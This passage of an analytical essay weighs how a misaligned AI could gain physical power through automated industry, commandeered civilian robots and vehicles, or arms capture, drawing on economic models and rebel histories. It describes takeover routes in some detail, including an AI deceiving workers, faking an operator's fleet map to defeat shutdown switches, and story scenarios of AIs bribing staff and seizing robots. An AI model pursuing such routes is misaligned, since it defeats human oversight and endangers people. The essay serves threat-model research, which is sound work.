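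Today's economy could not start growing at this speed, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* models the transition, starting from the point when AI and robots can already do all human work. In the model, electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time and about two more to double again. The number of robots goes from almost none to 20 million in around four years, and with equipment running at emergency hours it reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

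Binder's tables contain measured purchases from 2017, but the analysis assumes full automation. Part 1 of the series compares its result with earlier estimates, including Davidson and Hadshar's, but those also assume full automation, so their agreement does not make the assumption more likely. The person who posted a forum copy of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This criticism is fair, and a takeover argument needs more than possibility because the AI has to get the robots before people stop it.

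#### The tasks that robots cannot do

Some economists doubt that even extensive automation would lead to explosive growth. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American growth data to argue that "weak links" would restrain growth. A weak link is a necessary task that improves slowly and so holds back everything that depends on it. For example, a car plant with excellent welding robots still cannot finish a car if nobody can fit the wiring.

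Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the ones not yet automated. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks. This reply is strong on growth but weaker on takeover, because even an economy twenty times larger than today's could stop if people refused to do the tasks that still needed them. An AI would have to automate those tasks too before it could survive without people.

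The fastest estimates of industrial growth, as in *AI 2027*, are based on a comparison with living things. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that fruit flies can double their biomass in less than a week and some duckweeds in under two days, but they do not confidently predict that industry would grow as fast.

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | What people have measured | What the estimate assumes |
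|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid production, 2022–25 (Denain and Rivière) | 6 months | Approximate output of a very small industry | The trend continues at much larger numbers |
| Construction times (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | About 2.5 years | How long plants take to build | Factories can reproduce themselves in two years |
| Financial payback (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Under 6 months | Current robot prices and typical wages | Robots can replace workers, and wages stay high |
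| Purchases between industries (Binder) | About 1 year, or under 2 with delays | Production methods in 2017 | Machines can do all the work |
| Living things (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Days or weeks | Growth of insects and plants | Machines could copy themselves as quickly |

### American industry from 1940 to 1944

The American conversion to war production, which Kokotajlo takes as his precedent, shows how quickly a country can expand complex manufacturing when its government treats the matter as urgent. Historians' usual figures for aircraft, which include civil machines in the first two years, are roughly these:

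| Year | Aircraft built | Growth on the previous year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 12,800 | – | – |
| 1941 | 26,300 | 105% | 12 months |
| 1942 | 47,800 | 82% | 14 months |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 80% | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 12% | About 6 years |

With human workers and managers, annual aircraft output doubled about once a year for three years, then nearly levelled off. But a light trainer and a heavy bomber each count as one aircraft, so these figures don't reflect the shift to larger planes.

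Output of some products grew faster. Denain and Rivière find that production of American fighters grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the war and 2.8 a year during it, while the yearly factor for tanks rose from 2.57 to 4.47. Car factories that switched to military vehicles made much of this possible. There was hardly any synthetic rubber industry to convert, and building one took four years even with large sums of government money.

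Denain and Rivière conclude from the cases they consider most comparable, including drones for the war in Ukraine, that a surge in demand speeds up yearly growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For established kinds of robot, this would mean doubling every 10 to 16 months. The range overlaps with Binder's, but the two figures describe different things. Wartime aircraft plants drew their workers, metal and machine tools from the rest of the country, and the American economy as a whole did not double between 1940 and 1944. A robot industry that supplied all its own needs would have to double its mines, power stations and toolmakers as well as its final product, and no country has done that in a year.

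### What could slow the loop

Building new factories causes the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant is the usual example of fast construction. Published figures for how long it took range from 168 days to ten months, probably because writers choose different start and end points. Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. They estimate that an urgently built robot factory would take six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries, where converting an existing car plant might take only six to ten months.

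MacAskill and Moorhouse leave permits out of their calculation, though permits can take longer than construction. They argue that a country that waived its rules would soon have most of the world's industry, so others would feel pressure to follow. That may happen eventually, but even a year's hesitation would last as long as one of Binder's doublings. Industrial obstacles are also among the eight barriers that Steckler expects to slow military automation and give people time to respond.

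The supply of gears may limit robot production before factory capacity does. Each humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, which convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one at the joints. Makers currently produce about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a fairly simple humanoid needs six. Denain and Rivière calculate that even if robots took the entire supply, it would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think intense demand could raise reducer output ten- to thirtyfold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. If output then stayed at that level, building 100 million robots would take seven to twenty years.

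More dexterous hands would increase the demand for gears. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that this complexity could triple the number of reducers per robot. They say warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require such dexterity, but an AI that had to repair its own servers and chip factories might not be able to use simpler hands.

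Denain and Rivière's overall forecast is more cautious than the formula with a short doubling time implies. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. *AI 2027* exceeds that range two years earlier, with a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their forecast therefore describes the first few years well but doesn't rule out faster growth later.

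#### Machine tools, minerals and energy

Binder expects machine tools to be scarce at the start, because a country needs them to make almost every other machine, including more machine tools. This shortage passes quickly in the model. Machinery output doubles within months because it begins as a small part of the economy and other industries can redirect resources to it. The model assumes a planner who sends every resource where it will add most to growth. No government or market could do this as well, though a very capable AI might come closer.

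Minerals seem unlikely to stop growth for long. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of American output, so even a large rise in its costs has little effect on the total. Part 1 of Binder's series estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment per tonne once miners had exhausted the best deposits. Allowing for this reduces the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. But opening a new mine often takes a decade or more, much longer than the delays Binder considers realistic for factories.

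Oil is a harder limit, because building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Industry could switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, but the doubling time would then be closer to two years than one. Electricity supply is also slow to expand because power stations require a lot of equipment and already form a large part of the economy.

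#### How many chips does a robot need?

Part 1 of Binder's series allows about a kilowatt for each robot's body, and its central estimate is that matching a human brain takes a thousand trillion calculations a second. A server with eight chips can do about thirty times that and uses 12 kilowatts. On these figures, 100 million robots working continuously would need about 27 million chips. Their bodies would use 100 gigawatts and their servers 40, for a total of a little under a third of average American electricity consumption. The servers might use far more than the bodies if matching a brain takes many more calculations than the central estimate.

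The estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, supplying it would be harder than building the robots' bodies. It would take 2.7 billion chips in total, and the servers would use about 4,000 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity consumption.

One reader of Binder's first post expected advanced semiconductors to be the main obstacle, because a very complex industry with long lead times would have to expand enormously. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and that extra investment could make up for long lead times, but admitted to not having studied the problem in detail. The reader seems right about the early years, because extra investment can pay for several chip plants at once but cannot make the first new one open much sooner.

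### Building in secret or with permission

In a simple model, a secret project could begin with much less money than an open one and still grow quickly, because compound growth makes up for most of the difference. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* supposes that investors put a fixed share of national income into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. The whole economy doubles in about five years if they invest 13 per cent, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1 per cent.

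The model does not cover secrecy, and it supports the idea of building in secret less than it first appears to. In the United States, 0.1 per cent of national income is about $30 billion a year, a large sum to spend without explanation. The automated industry would also have to grow as large as the present American economy before total output doubled.

An AI might more easily hide a factory like Agility Robotics' RoboFab, which covers 70,000 square feet. RoboFab makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year, according to Denain and Rivière, and Agility hopes to reach 10,000 a year with a staff of 500. Even at that rate, a hidden factory of this size would need ten years to make the example's 100,000 robots. It would also have to buy 200,000 to 400,000 reducers a year from outside suppliers, and every order would increase the risk of discovery.

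Making ten million humanoids a year would require around 110 million square feet of factory space, or about ten square kilometres. Denain and Rivière compare this to 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and estimate that it would take 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Authorised builders could recruit these people openly and pay them with investors' money. An AI building in secret would have to deceive them, unless it already had robots capable of doing the work.

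An AI that builds robots with permission has to keep that permission. Owners can inspect the factories, sell the robots to someone else or halt production when demand falls. The AI would also have to design robots that did what customers wanted for years and still obeyed the AI later. An AI that built in secret would have fewer people to satisfy, but any supplier or accomplice could expose the project.

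Weapons can be much smaller than robot workers, so secretly building enough for an attack is more plausible than secretly building an economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar, and suggest that someone might build them quickly and secretly. They give the volume of a 4 by 4 by 2 centimetre box as 16 cubic centimetres when it is 32, but 8 billion such boxes would still just fit if packed without gaps. Making the drones would be much harder than storing them. At the 2025 production rate of about 16 million drones of all kinds, making 8 billion would take 500 years.

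An attacker would not need nearly that many to defeat or deter an army. The war in Ukraine has shown that small drones do not need large factories either. Denain and Rivière report that production of first-person-view drones began in small workshops and rose to more than 2 million a year. An AI with human accomplices could perhaps assemble a dangerous number of drones without building anything like a robot economy. But like captured weapons, the drones could not maintain the AI's hardware afterwards.

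On a larger scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that someone might seize an automated military through hacking, back doors or insiders, or that a company at the technological frontier might build a new one from scratch, possibly very quickly. They are discussing people who want power. So is Tom Davidson in the interview *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), which distinguishes military coups from "self-built hard power". A misaligned AI that ran such a company's factories could get the same army through authorised building, even if the owners did not want a coup.

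## Turning civilian robots and vehicles to the purpose

An AI that commandeered civilian machines would not have to break into guarded arsenals or build a conspicuous new industry. Companies already own such machines and keep buying more to save on wages. The machines can also do work that weapons cannot, and an AI that had won with captured missiles would badly need that work done. A factory arm can lift and weld, a driverless car could carry spare parts to a data centre, and a more capable robot might one day install them.

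Few people regard the spread of civilian robots and driverless vehicles as a threat to the state, and military planners do not count them when comparing armies. People worry instead about accidents and lost jobs, and those worries lead to safety rules and labour disputes.

An AI could gain control of a civilian fleet by breaking into the operator's systems, or it might already be the software the operator uses to direct the machines. It could also ask a company to provide machines. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) collects stories about how AI might lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. In one, an AI that makes content for a social media company emails a robotics firm to request drones and humanoids that can play sports for its viewers. The firm supplies them at a discount as a publicity stunt.

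### The fleets in 2026

Factories have by far the most robots capable of heavy work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number in use at 5 million in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 that year, slightly more than Denain and Rivière's estimate. China installed 354,000 and the United States fewer than 40,000, so an AI that controlled only American systems would reach only a small part of the world's supply.

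Nobody seems to publish a world total for driverless taxis, but figures for four operators add up to about 9,000. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had roughly 4,000 in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). The Chinese operator Pony AI had 2,768 at the end of September, according to its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 Tesla vehicles on the Texas state register in November, but notes that a registered car may not be in service. Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest service in China according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, has more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan alone. The true total is probably higher, since these figures leave out Apollo Go's cars in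 other cities and several smaller operators.

Figures for warehouse robots and drones are less complete. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, but that figure covers only a sample of suppliers and excludes older robots that still work. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed a million robots. The US aviation regulator had more than 400,000 commercial drones on its register that year.

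| Fleet | Latest count | What the machines can do | Dependence on a central operator | What they could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million in use in 2025 | Weld, paint, lift and assemble, usually from a fixed base | Low: most take instructions from a controller in the same factory | Production |
| Driverless taxis | About 9,000 in the partial count for late 2026 | Carry a few people or light goods on roads they know | High: operators assign trips and help cars that get stuck | Transport for either purpose, and blocked roads |
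| Warehouse robots | 1 million at Amazon in 2025 | Move shelves and parcels across flat floors | High: one system usually directs all the robots in a building | Production, by keeping supplies moving |
| Commercial drones | More than 400,000 on the US register in 2025 | Film, survey and carry small loads | Mixed: most have their own pilot, but delivery fleets share a control centre | A little force, and inspection work |
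| Household robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Mostly cleaning and other chores | Mixed: many connect to their maker's servers | Neither |

The number of robots is a poor measure of physical power. Shops sold almost seven times as many household robots in one year as there are robots in all the world's factories, but household robots such as vacuum cleaners could not control or repair a building.

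Security researchers have publicly disclosed flaws in several makers' commercial robots, some of which could let an outsider take control of a robot. These flaws make it more plausible that an AI could commandeer robots, but to get a useful workforce, it would have to control many different robot models at once and know each robot's surroundings.

### Robot companies that can defend themselves

Critch and Tsimerman's most relevant story is about companies rather than a misaligned AI. AI firms automate most of their own research in 2025, including robot design. By 2027 humanoids can do almost any human job, and by 2029 private fleets mine and manufacture enough to produce more robots without outside help. Nobody is sure whether the companies could also defend themselves with these fleets, and people argue fiercely about it.

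Governments feel threatened but cannot agree on how to respond. One political side supports the established arms industry and the other supports the robot companies, so most legislatures pass no laws. The more authoritarian states take over their robot industries. Firms elsewhere point to those states as a danger and ask for permission to defend their home countries with their own machines. Legislatures stall on that too. Employees start to see their company as their protector, those who disagree leave, and the firms build far more robots than their customers want.

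Fighting begins when foreign spy drones enter one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. When its own government sends police, the company secretly launches a cyberattack on that government, hoping to distract it and turn its anger on the foreign enemy. The government traces the attack and responds with military force, and robot companies around the world begin fighting their own states. One firm has secretly used its robots to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon, which it releases after another company is attacked, killing most of humanity.

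A misaligned AI could take the executives' place in this story with few changes. Turning the existing fleets against the government would be commandeering. Any surplus robots the AI had ordered for its own ends, while their owners thought they were for defence, would count as authorised building.

The governments' hesitation is the most useful part of the story because it does not depend on anyone being foolish. An official who sent soldiers against a self-sufficient company would lose the goods it made and might lose to its robots. Waiting for better information is reasonable when the company's strength is uncertain, but the fleet grows in the meantime. The story is less convincing about self-defence, because large numbers of mining and factory robots do not amount to an air defence system, and Critch and Tsimerman do not explain what weapons the companies use before the pathogen.

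The dates already look too early. In September 2026 the International Federation of Robotics reported that most uses of humanoids were still specialised and often needed a person to control the robot remotely. A delay would not weaken the argument about hesitation, but it would give governments more time to settle their disagreements.

A small real case suggests that governments can act quickly when a civilian fleet fails in public. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). China then suspended new licences for driverless vehicles across the country, as S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports. This is weak evidence against Critch and Tsimerman, because they expect authoritarian governments to take control and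 democratic ones to stall. The suspension also did not end the industry's growth, and by September Pony AI was on course for its target of 3,500 taxis by the end of the year.

The same collection includes a story in which AI systems themselves are the aggressors. After acquiring its sports robots, the social media AI bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over the code of a more general AI. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people, though more than a few per cent, accept them as a government, and this side wins a world war with the AIs' help. The AIs don't build a robot economy that can do without people until after the war. The commandeered machines therefore serve mainly to make the announcement credible, while human allies do much of the fighting.

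### How much work it took to convert merchant ships

States have often converted civilian machines to military use quickly, and their experience shows which conversions are easy. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain had to send an army about 8,000 miles and had too few naval transports, so it requisitioned or chartered more than forty merchant ships. Workers in Southampton fitted helicopter decks to the cruise liner *Canberra*, which sailed with marines and paratroopers a week after the invasion. The container ship *Atlantic Conveyor* needed about ten days in a naval dockyard before it could carry aircraft.

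These ships did nearly the same job as before, carrying people and cargo, and they still could not protect themselves. *Atlantic Conveyor* had no defences against missiles, and on 25 May an Argentine attack set her on fire and killed twelve men. The landing force lost three of its four large Chinook helicopters with her, and many of the troops had to cross the island on foot.

Britain had tried to turn liners into fighting ships in the Second World War, with worse results. The Royal Navy requisitioned the *Rawalpindi* in August 1939, gave her eight old six-inch guns and had her on patrol by October. She still lacked a warship's armour and fire control when she met two German battleships in November, and they sank her in about forty minutes.

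An AI, too, would probably find civilian vehicles easier to use for transport than for combat. A driverless lorry can deliver ammunition as easily as groceries, but bolting a weapon to it would not make it a tank. Some machines might be converted through software faster than any dockyard could convert a ship, because a new instruction can reach a whole fleet in minutes. Physical changes would still require spare parts, as well as welders and electricians or robots able to do their work. Britain also had willing owners, trained crews and a navy to escort the ships. An AI acting against the owners' wishes would lack most of that help.

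### Can robots built for one job do another?

Most robots now do a single job, and an arm that welds car doors cannot mend a power line. The International Federation of Robotics uses an official definition of an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", which suggests more flexibility than an AI would find in most factories. The arm can follow a new program, but its gripper fits certain parts, the conveyor delivers those parts to a certain place, and a fence may surround the installation. People usually change all of these by hand when a factory switches products.

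An AI could avoid some of this by leaving the robots where they are and taking what they make. If it had a use for vans, for example, it could take them from a vehicle plant without reprogramming the robots. This answers part of the objection, but the AI would be limited to products that people had already chosen to make, and it would still need people to supply the production line. Suppose, for illustration, that software alone could move 5 per cent of the world's industrial robots to useful new tasks. That would be 250,000 machines, scattered among factories that mostly depend on human staff. The objection currently holds for nearly all factory robots, and it will weaken only if companies buy machines that can change tasks without new equipment.

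### Harm without defeating an army

Few civilian machines could damage a defended target. Nine thousand taxis would pose no threat to an armoured division, even if the AI controlled them all. Soldiers can shoot at a car or put concrete blocks in its way, and armies that face small drones have learned to jam their radio links.

But an army also depends on roads, ports and fuel deliveries, which are less well defended. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes how stalled taxis blocked traffic and left some passengers stranded on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no injuries, and the police and company staff could deal with the stationary cars. A much larger fleet of driverless lorries could do more harm by stopping, especially if the army had cut its own drivers to save money.

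Obstruction of this kind can delay soldiers but cannot make them surrender. An AI would need something else to win, such as captured weapons or a pathogen, and would use the civilian fleets to support that effort and keep its own hardware running.

### Who can switch the fleet off?

A fleet controlled from one place is easier to capture than thousands of separate machines, but its owner can also stop it from there. In the Wuhan failure, for example, police suspected that a single system failure had affected the whole fleet, and the cars made safety stops. Engineers generally design driverless cars to stop when something goes wrong, so halting a fleet would be much easier for an AI than directing it.

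The owner's switch is less reliable if the AI controls the system that sends the command. The AI could show the operator a map of stationary cars while the real cars kept driving. A separate switch that bypasses the main software would solve this problem if somebody was willing to use it. Shutting down every warehouse robot on a suspicion would cost a retailer a lot of money, so managers might spend hours looking for an ordinary fault first.

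Owners can also take the cruder step of no longer charging or maintaining the machines. Waymo needs people to help its cars remotely in difficult situations and depot staff to charge and maintain them, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). As a hypothetical example, a car that can travel 400 kilometres on a full charge and averages 20 kilometres an hour in traffic would stop after 20 hours of driving. An AI could park some cars to save their batteries, but it could not recharge them without staff or suitable robots.

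Many factory robots take orders only from equipment in their own building, so an AI could not easily seize them all at once, but their owners could not switch them all off at once either. An AI that had spent years as the trusted production software in thousands of factories might be able to seize them anyway. It would then be in a stronger position than an intruder in a taxi network, because each factory would have to discover the danger and respond separately.

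### The level of automation at which this would matter

How long a fleet could run without its human staff is a better guide to its value than its size. On the figures above, a taxi fleet would last about a day. A typical assembly line might stop within hours, when the first bin of parts ran out or a component jammed. An AI that commandeered such machines could cause a crisis in that time, but it could not rely on them to sustain itself.

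Taking over civilian robots and vehicles would matter a great deal for production once fleets could run unattended for months. The machines would have to charge, load and repair one another, and switch between jobs with only a change of software. They would also have to work in power stations, mines and chip factories as well as warehouses.

Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems allows a rough estimate of how many robots an AI would need. Suppose there are 30 million of these people and, as MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their calculation, one robot working around the clock does as much as five of them. Six million robots could then replace the whole workforce. The world's factories already contain nearly that many robots, but hardly any could do the necessary jobs. Humanoids might eventually be flexible enough, but there are at most about 100,000 of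 them. An AI would need about sixty times as many, and they would have to be far more capable.

More factory arms of the present kind will not close this gap. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations to rise to 806,000 in 2029. Even if no robot wore out, the total would be a little under 8 million by the end of that year. This exceeds the six million in the example, but even with control of them all, the AI would still be unable to replace a cable in a data centre.

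Commandeering could matter sooner for force, because an AI could immobilise an army that relied on driverless vehicles even if the fleet was not self-sufficient. Driverless vehicles would only need to carry most of a country's food, fuel and military supplies, with too few human drivers left to take over. Robotaxi figures give some idea of how far off that is. The Straits Times cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China could have a million driverless taxis by 2035, more than a hundred times the partial world count for 2026. Even a fleet of that size would mostly carry passengers, so the number of driverless lorries, and of people still able to drive the old ones, would be a better measure of this dependence.

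## What rebels and rising powers did: capture arms or make them

No AI has armed itself, but many human groups have started with few weapons and ended with armies. Their histories suggest that such groups first capture heavy weapons such as artillery and tanks, then begin producing the supplies that fighting uses up, above all ammunition.

There is good reason to expect this, because a howitzer can last for decades but each shell can be fired only once. A captured stock of ammunition lasts S ÷ (u − m) days, where S is the number of rounds captured, u is the number the army fires each day and m is the number it makes each day. Suppose, with invented figures, that rebels capture a million rounds and fire 20,000 a day. The stock will last 50 days if they make no ammunition and 200 days if they make 15,000 rounds a day.

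The table compares four rebel movements with two rising states. All six had some success, and the table leaves out movements that captured nothing and soon collapsed, so it cannot show how often either method works. The largest Chinese and Czech capture totals are the captors' own claims.

| Case | Captured | Made | From outside suppliers | Order | What ran short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communists, 1927–49 | About 54,000 guns and mortars and 620 tanks from 1946 to 1950 | Grenades and cartridges, later more than 500,000 shells | Japanese arms that Soviet troops let them take | Capture beside small workshops, then outside help and large-scale production | Cartridges, then shells |
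| Viet Minh, 1945–54 | French and Japanese small arms, and about 5,000 howitzer shells in 1954 | Grenades, mines and rocket launchers | 14,000 rifles and pistols and 60 guns from China in mid-1950, and 24 howitzers later | Capture and workshops, then Chinese supply | Artillery until 1950, shells afterwards |
| Islamic State, 2013–17 | 2,300 armoured vehicles in one city, plus howitzers and tanks | Probably tens of thousands of rockets and mortar rounds | Arms meant for Syrian rebels, and chemicals from Turkey | Capture, then diverted supplies and mass production | Spare parts, then territory |
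| Myanmar's resistance, since 2021 | Rifles, then howitzers and armoured vehicles from late 2023 | Rifles, mines and bombs for drones | Arms from older rebel armies, and commercial drones | Production, then purchase, then large captures | Ammunition |
| Meiji Japan, 1868–1912 | One Chinese battleship and six Russian ones | Its own battleships from 1905 | All six battleships it had when it went to war in 1904 | Purchase, capture, production | Battleships and shells |
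| Germany, 1938–42 | 469 Czech tanks and 3 million shells | About 1,400 tanks in a captured Czech factory | Romanian oil, and Soviet raw materials until 1941 | Production at home, capture, production in captured plants | Fuel and spare parts |

### The Islamic State's captured vehicles

The Islamic State, a jihadist group that ruled much of Iraq and Syria, took the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, one day after fighting began. Iraq's prime minister said his forces lost 2,300 American-made Humvees there, according to AFP's *Iraq lost 2,300 Humvee armoured vehicles in Mosul* (2015). Amnesty International's *Taking Stock* (2015), which draws on thousands of images and hundreds of videos, reports that the group also took howitzers, Soviet-designed tanks and hundreds of light armoured vehicles from the Iraqi and Syrian armies.

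The group could not use everything it took. It captured American Abrams tanks, but Amnesty International found no evidence that it used them in later fighting and believes it destroyed them all. It had more than a dozen types of light armoured vehicle but relied on only a few. Supply and maintenance were difficult, which Amnesty International considers the reason the group began making its own weapons. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iraqi PM*, fighters also used up some captured Humvees by lining them with explosives for suicide bombings.

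The share of the whole arsenal that came from capture is harder to establish. Amnesty International thinks most of it came from the Iraqi army. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) relies on physical inspection instead of pictures. Between 2014 and 2017 the organisation's investigators followed the front lines and examined 1,832 weapons and 40,984 rounds of ammunition that other forces had recovered from the group. They could attribute only 12 per cent of the weapons to Iraqi government stocks.

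The two findings are closer than they look, because the 12 per cent is a minimum. It consists of 171 weapons with an Iraqi stamp from before 2003 and 42 that suppliers confirmed they had sold to Iraq. Suppliers had answered only 67 enquiries, so nearly two-thirds of the weapons they could identify had gone to the Iraqi government. That proportion may not hold for the rest, since the investigators mostly enquired about weapons of special interest. American weapons made up just 2 per cent of the sample but featured heavily in the group's propaganda, so a study based on images could overstate their share. The 2 per cent may also be too low, because the investigators suspect that soldiers handed on the most prized rifles before anyone could record them. Capture was clearly an important source of weapons, but its exact share is unknown.

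The age of the arms fits the expected pattern better. The group could fight with old rifles but needed a constant supply of new ammunition and rockets. More than 60 per cent of the weapons dated from before 1990 and fewer than 2 per cent from 2010 or later, though the investigators could date fewer than half of them. Among the ammunition, more than 15 per cent dated from 2010 or later. Nearly 40 per cent of the anti-tank rockets of the two main types in Iraq had been made since 2014.

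The Islamic State stopped capturing large quantities of arms after 2014, when its advance slowed. It then obtained weapons that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought in eastern Europe, apparently for Syrian opposition forces. It captured some of these from the opposition, and fighters who changed sides brought others. One guided anti-tank weapon went from a European factory to the Islamic State in Iraq, by way of the United States and Syria, within two months. Conflict Armament Research concludes that foreign deliveries gave the group far more weapons, and better ones, than it could have captured on the battlefield alone.

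### Factories with quality inspectors

Conflict Armament Research's *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State's military production* (2016) describes six Islamic State arms factories that investigators reached on the eastern edge of Mosul in November 2016, while Iraqi forces were fighting their way into the city. The largest were foundries of about 10,000 square metres, and the smallest were workshops of about 30. Each site did one stage of the work and sent the unfinished rounds on to the next. Workers broke up car engines, melted the metal and cast it into shell bodies, which other workshops machined, filled, painted and labelled.

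A central office for standardisation and quality control set the dimensions. Its inspectors worked in every factory and labelled each finished round with its weight, size and date. Managers used printed forms to record the number of rounds made and rejected, any stoppages and any injuries to workers. When the investigators measured finished rounds, most matched the specifications to a tenth of a millimetre. An expert from the investigators' organisation told von Hein, in *'IS' weapons production unprecedented*, that the quality was "way beyond what we have seen before" from insurgents.

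This consistency mattered because a crew can use ammunition from a distant workshop only if it fits the weapon and flies as the crew expects. An army that fires irregular home-made shells from captured mortars cannot fix that problem with better fighters.

In six days, the investigators saw more than 5,000 rockets and mortar rounds under construction and over 500 finished rounds that Iraqi soldiers had recovered in battle. They infer that the group had made tens of thousands in the preceding months. This is an estimate, because nobody found a complete production record, but the labels support it. Most of the finished rounds dated from October, after the offensive had begun, so shells were reaching the front within weeks of leaving the factory. This also suggests that the group had no large reserve.

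With its own factories, the Islamic State no longer needed arms dealers, but it still depended on outside suppliers for materials. Scrap metal was available locally, while most of the chemicals came from the Turkish civilian market, often in bulk and from the same distributors over several years. The group also used Turkish cement for its moulds and Turkish grease for its machines. The factories were also easy to lose because they had to stay in one place. Iraqi forces captured the foundries when they took the eastern suburbs of Mosul, and they held the whole city by July 2017.

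The order of events is a little uncertain. Large-scale production became visible after the major captures of 2014, which fits the pattern. But HSToday reports that the group's ideologues were discussing weapons production as early as 2013, and that one document called for local factories so the group would not depend on arms dealers. Its leaders had therefore thought about production before they captured Mosul, even if capturing the city gave them a place to do it.

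### Rebels with a friend across the border

Mao (1936), in *Problems of Strategy in China's Revolutionary War*, gave the best-known argument for taking arms from the enemy. He used it for lectures at the Red Army College when his forces were small and poor. He told his students that they had a claim on the output of the arsenals of London and of Hanyang, a city in central China where the government made rifles, and that the enemy's transport would deliver it. He thought the Communists should set up workshops but not come to depend on them.

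The Chinese Communists had to capture ammunition to fight a serious battle because their early workshops made so little. According to Chinese accounts, the Communists' main arsenal of the early 1930s repaired about 40,000 rifles and made about 400,000 cartridges, or about ten for each repaired rifle.

An army that relies on capture can get only the weapons its enemy brings, a weakness that Mao's joke leaves out. For most of the 1930s, that meant rifles and machine guns. The Communists got large amounts of artillery only after Japan's defeat in 1945, when Soviet troops in Manchuria let them take Japanese stocks, though historians still dispute how much they received. From 1946, as whole armies surrendered, they also captured most of their opponents' equipment, much of it American.

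The Communists then increased production to match. At Dalian, a port under Soviet control, they took over former Japanese factories and made more than half a million artillery shells. The Nationalist army could not attack the port without risking war with the Soviet Union. This large-scale ammunition production fits the pattern, but it depended on captured factories and Soviet protection.

The Viet Minh, who fought French rule in Vietnam, started in a similar way but got their heavy weapons from a different source. They began in 1945 with French and Japanese small arms, and their workshops were soon making grenades and mines. By 1947, engineers under Tran Dai Nghia, who had trained in France, had copied the American bazooka. None of these weapons could destroy a well-built French fort. The decisive change came when the Communists won in China, which gave the Viet Minh a supplier on their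 northern border. Between April and September 1950, China sent them 14,000 rifles and pistols, about 1,700 machine guns and recoilless rifles, 150 mortars and 60 guns.

The Viet Minh won the war at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Their heaviest field guns there were 24 American howitzers supplied by China, which had captured such guns from its own enemies. The howitzers fired about 20,000 shells. According to Vietnamese accounts, about 5,000 of these were shells that the French had dropped by parachute and the Viet Minh had captured. This reversed the usual pattern, because the Viet Minh got their heavy weapons from a foreign government and captured a good part of the ammunition.

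In Myanmar, the new resistance forces started by making weapons. When the army seized power in February 2021, its opponents had hunting guns and little else, so they made single-shot rifles, mines and eventually semi-automatic weapons with 3D-printed parts. The analyst Ye Myo Hein estimated in late 2022 that about 20 per cent of the new forces had military weapons, another 40 per cent had home-made ones, and the rest had neither. The resistance also bought or borrowed better arms from ethnic armies that had fought the state for decades, and adapted commercial drones, most of them Chinese, to drop small bombs.

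The big captures came later and went mainly to those older armies. In October 2023 three of them began an offensive in which they overran more than a hundred military posts within weeks and captured howitzers and armoured vehicles. Home-made rifles had helped the newer groups survive long enough to benefit. In August 2025 the United Wa State Army, the most powerful of the ethnic armies and an important source of weapons, told its allies that Chinese pressure was forcing it to stop supplying them. Two months later one of those allies agreed to give back two towns. A shortage of ammunition was only one reason, since China had also closed border crossings and pressed for ceasefires. But rebels with captured howitzers still needed a supply of shells.

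### Germany gained an arms industry

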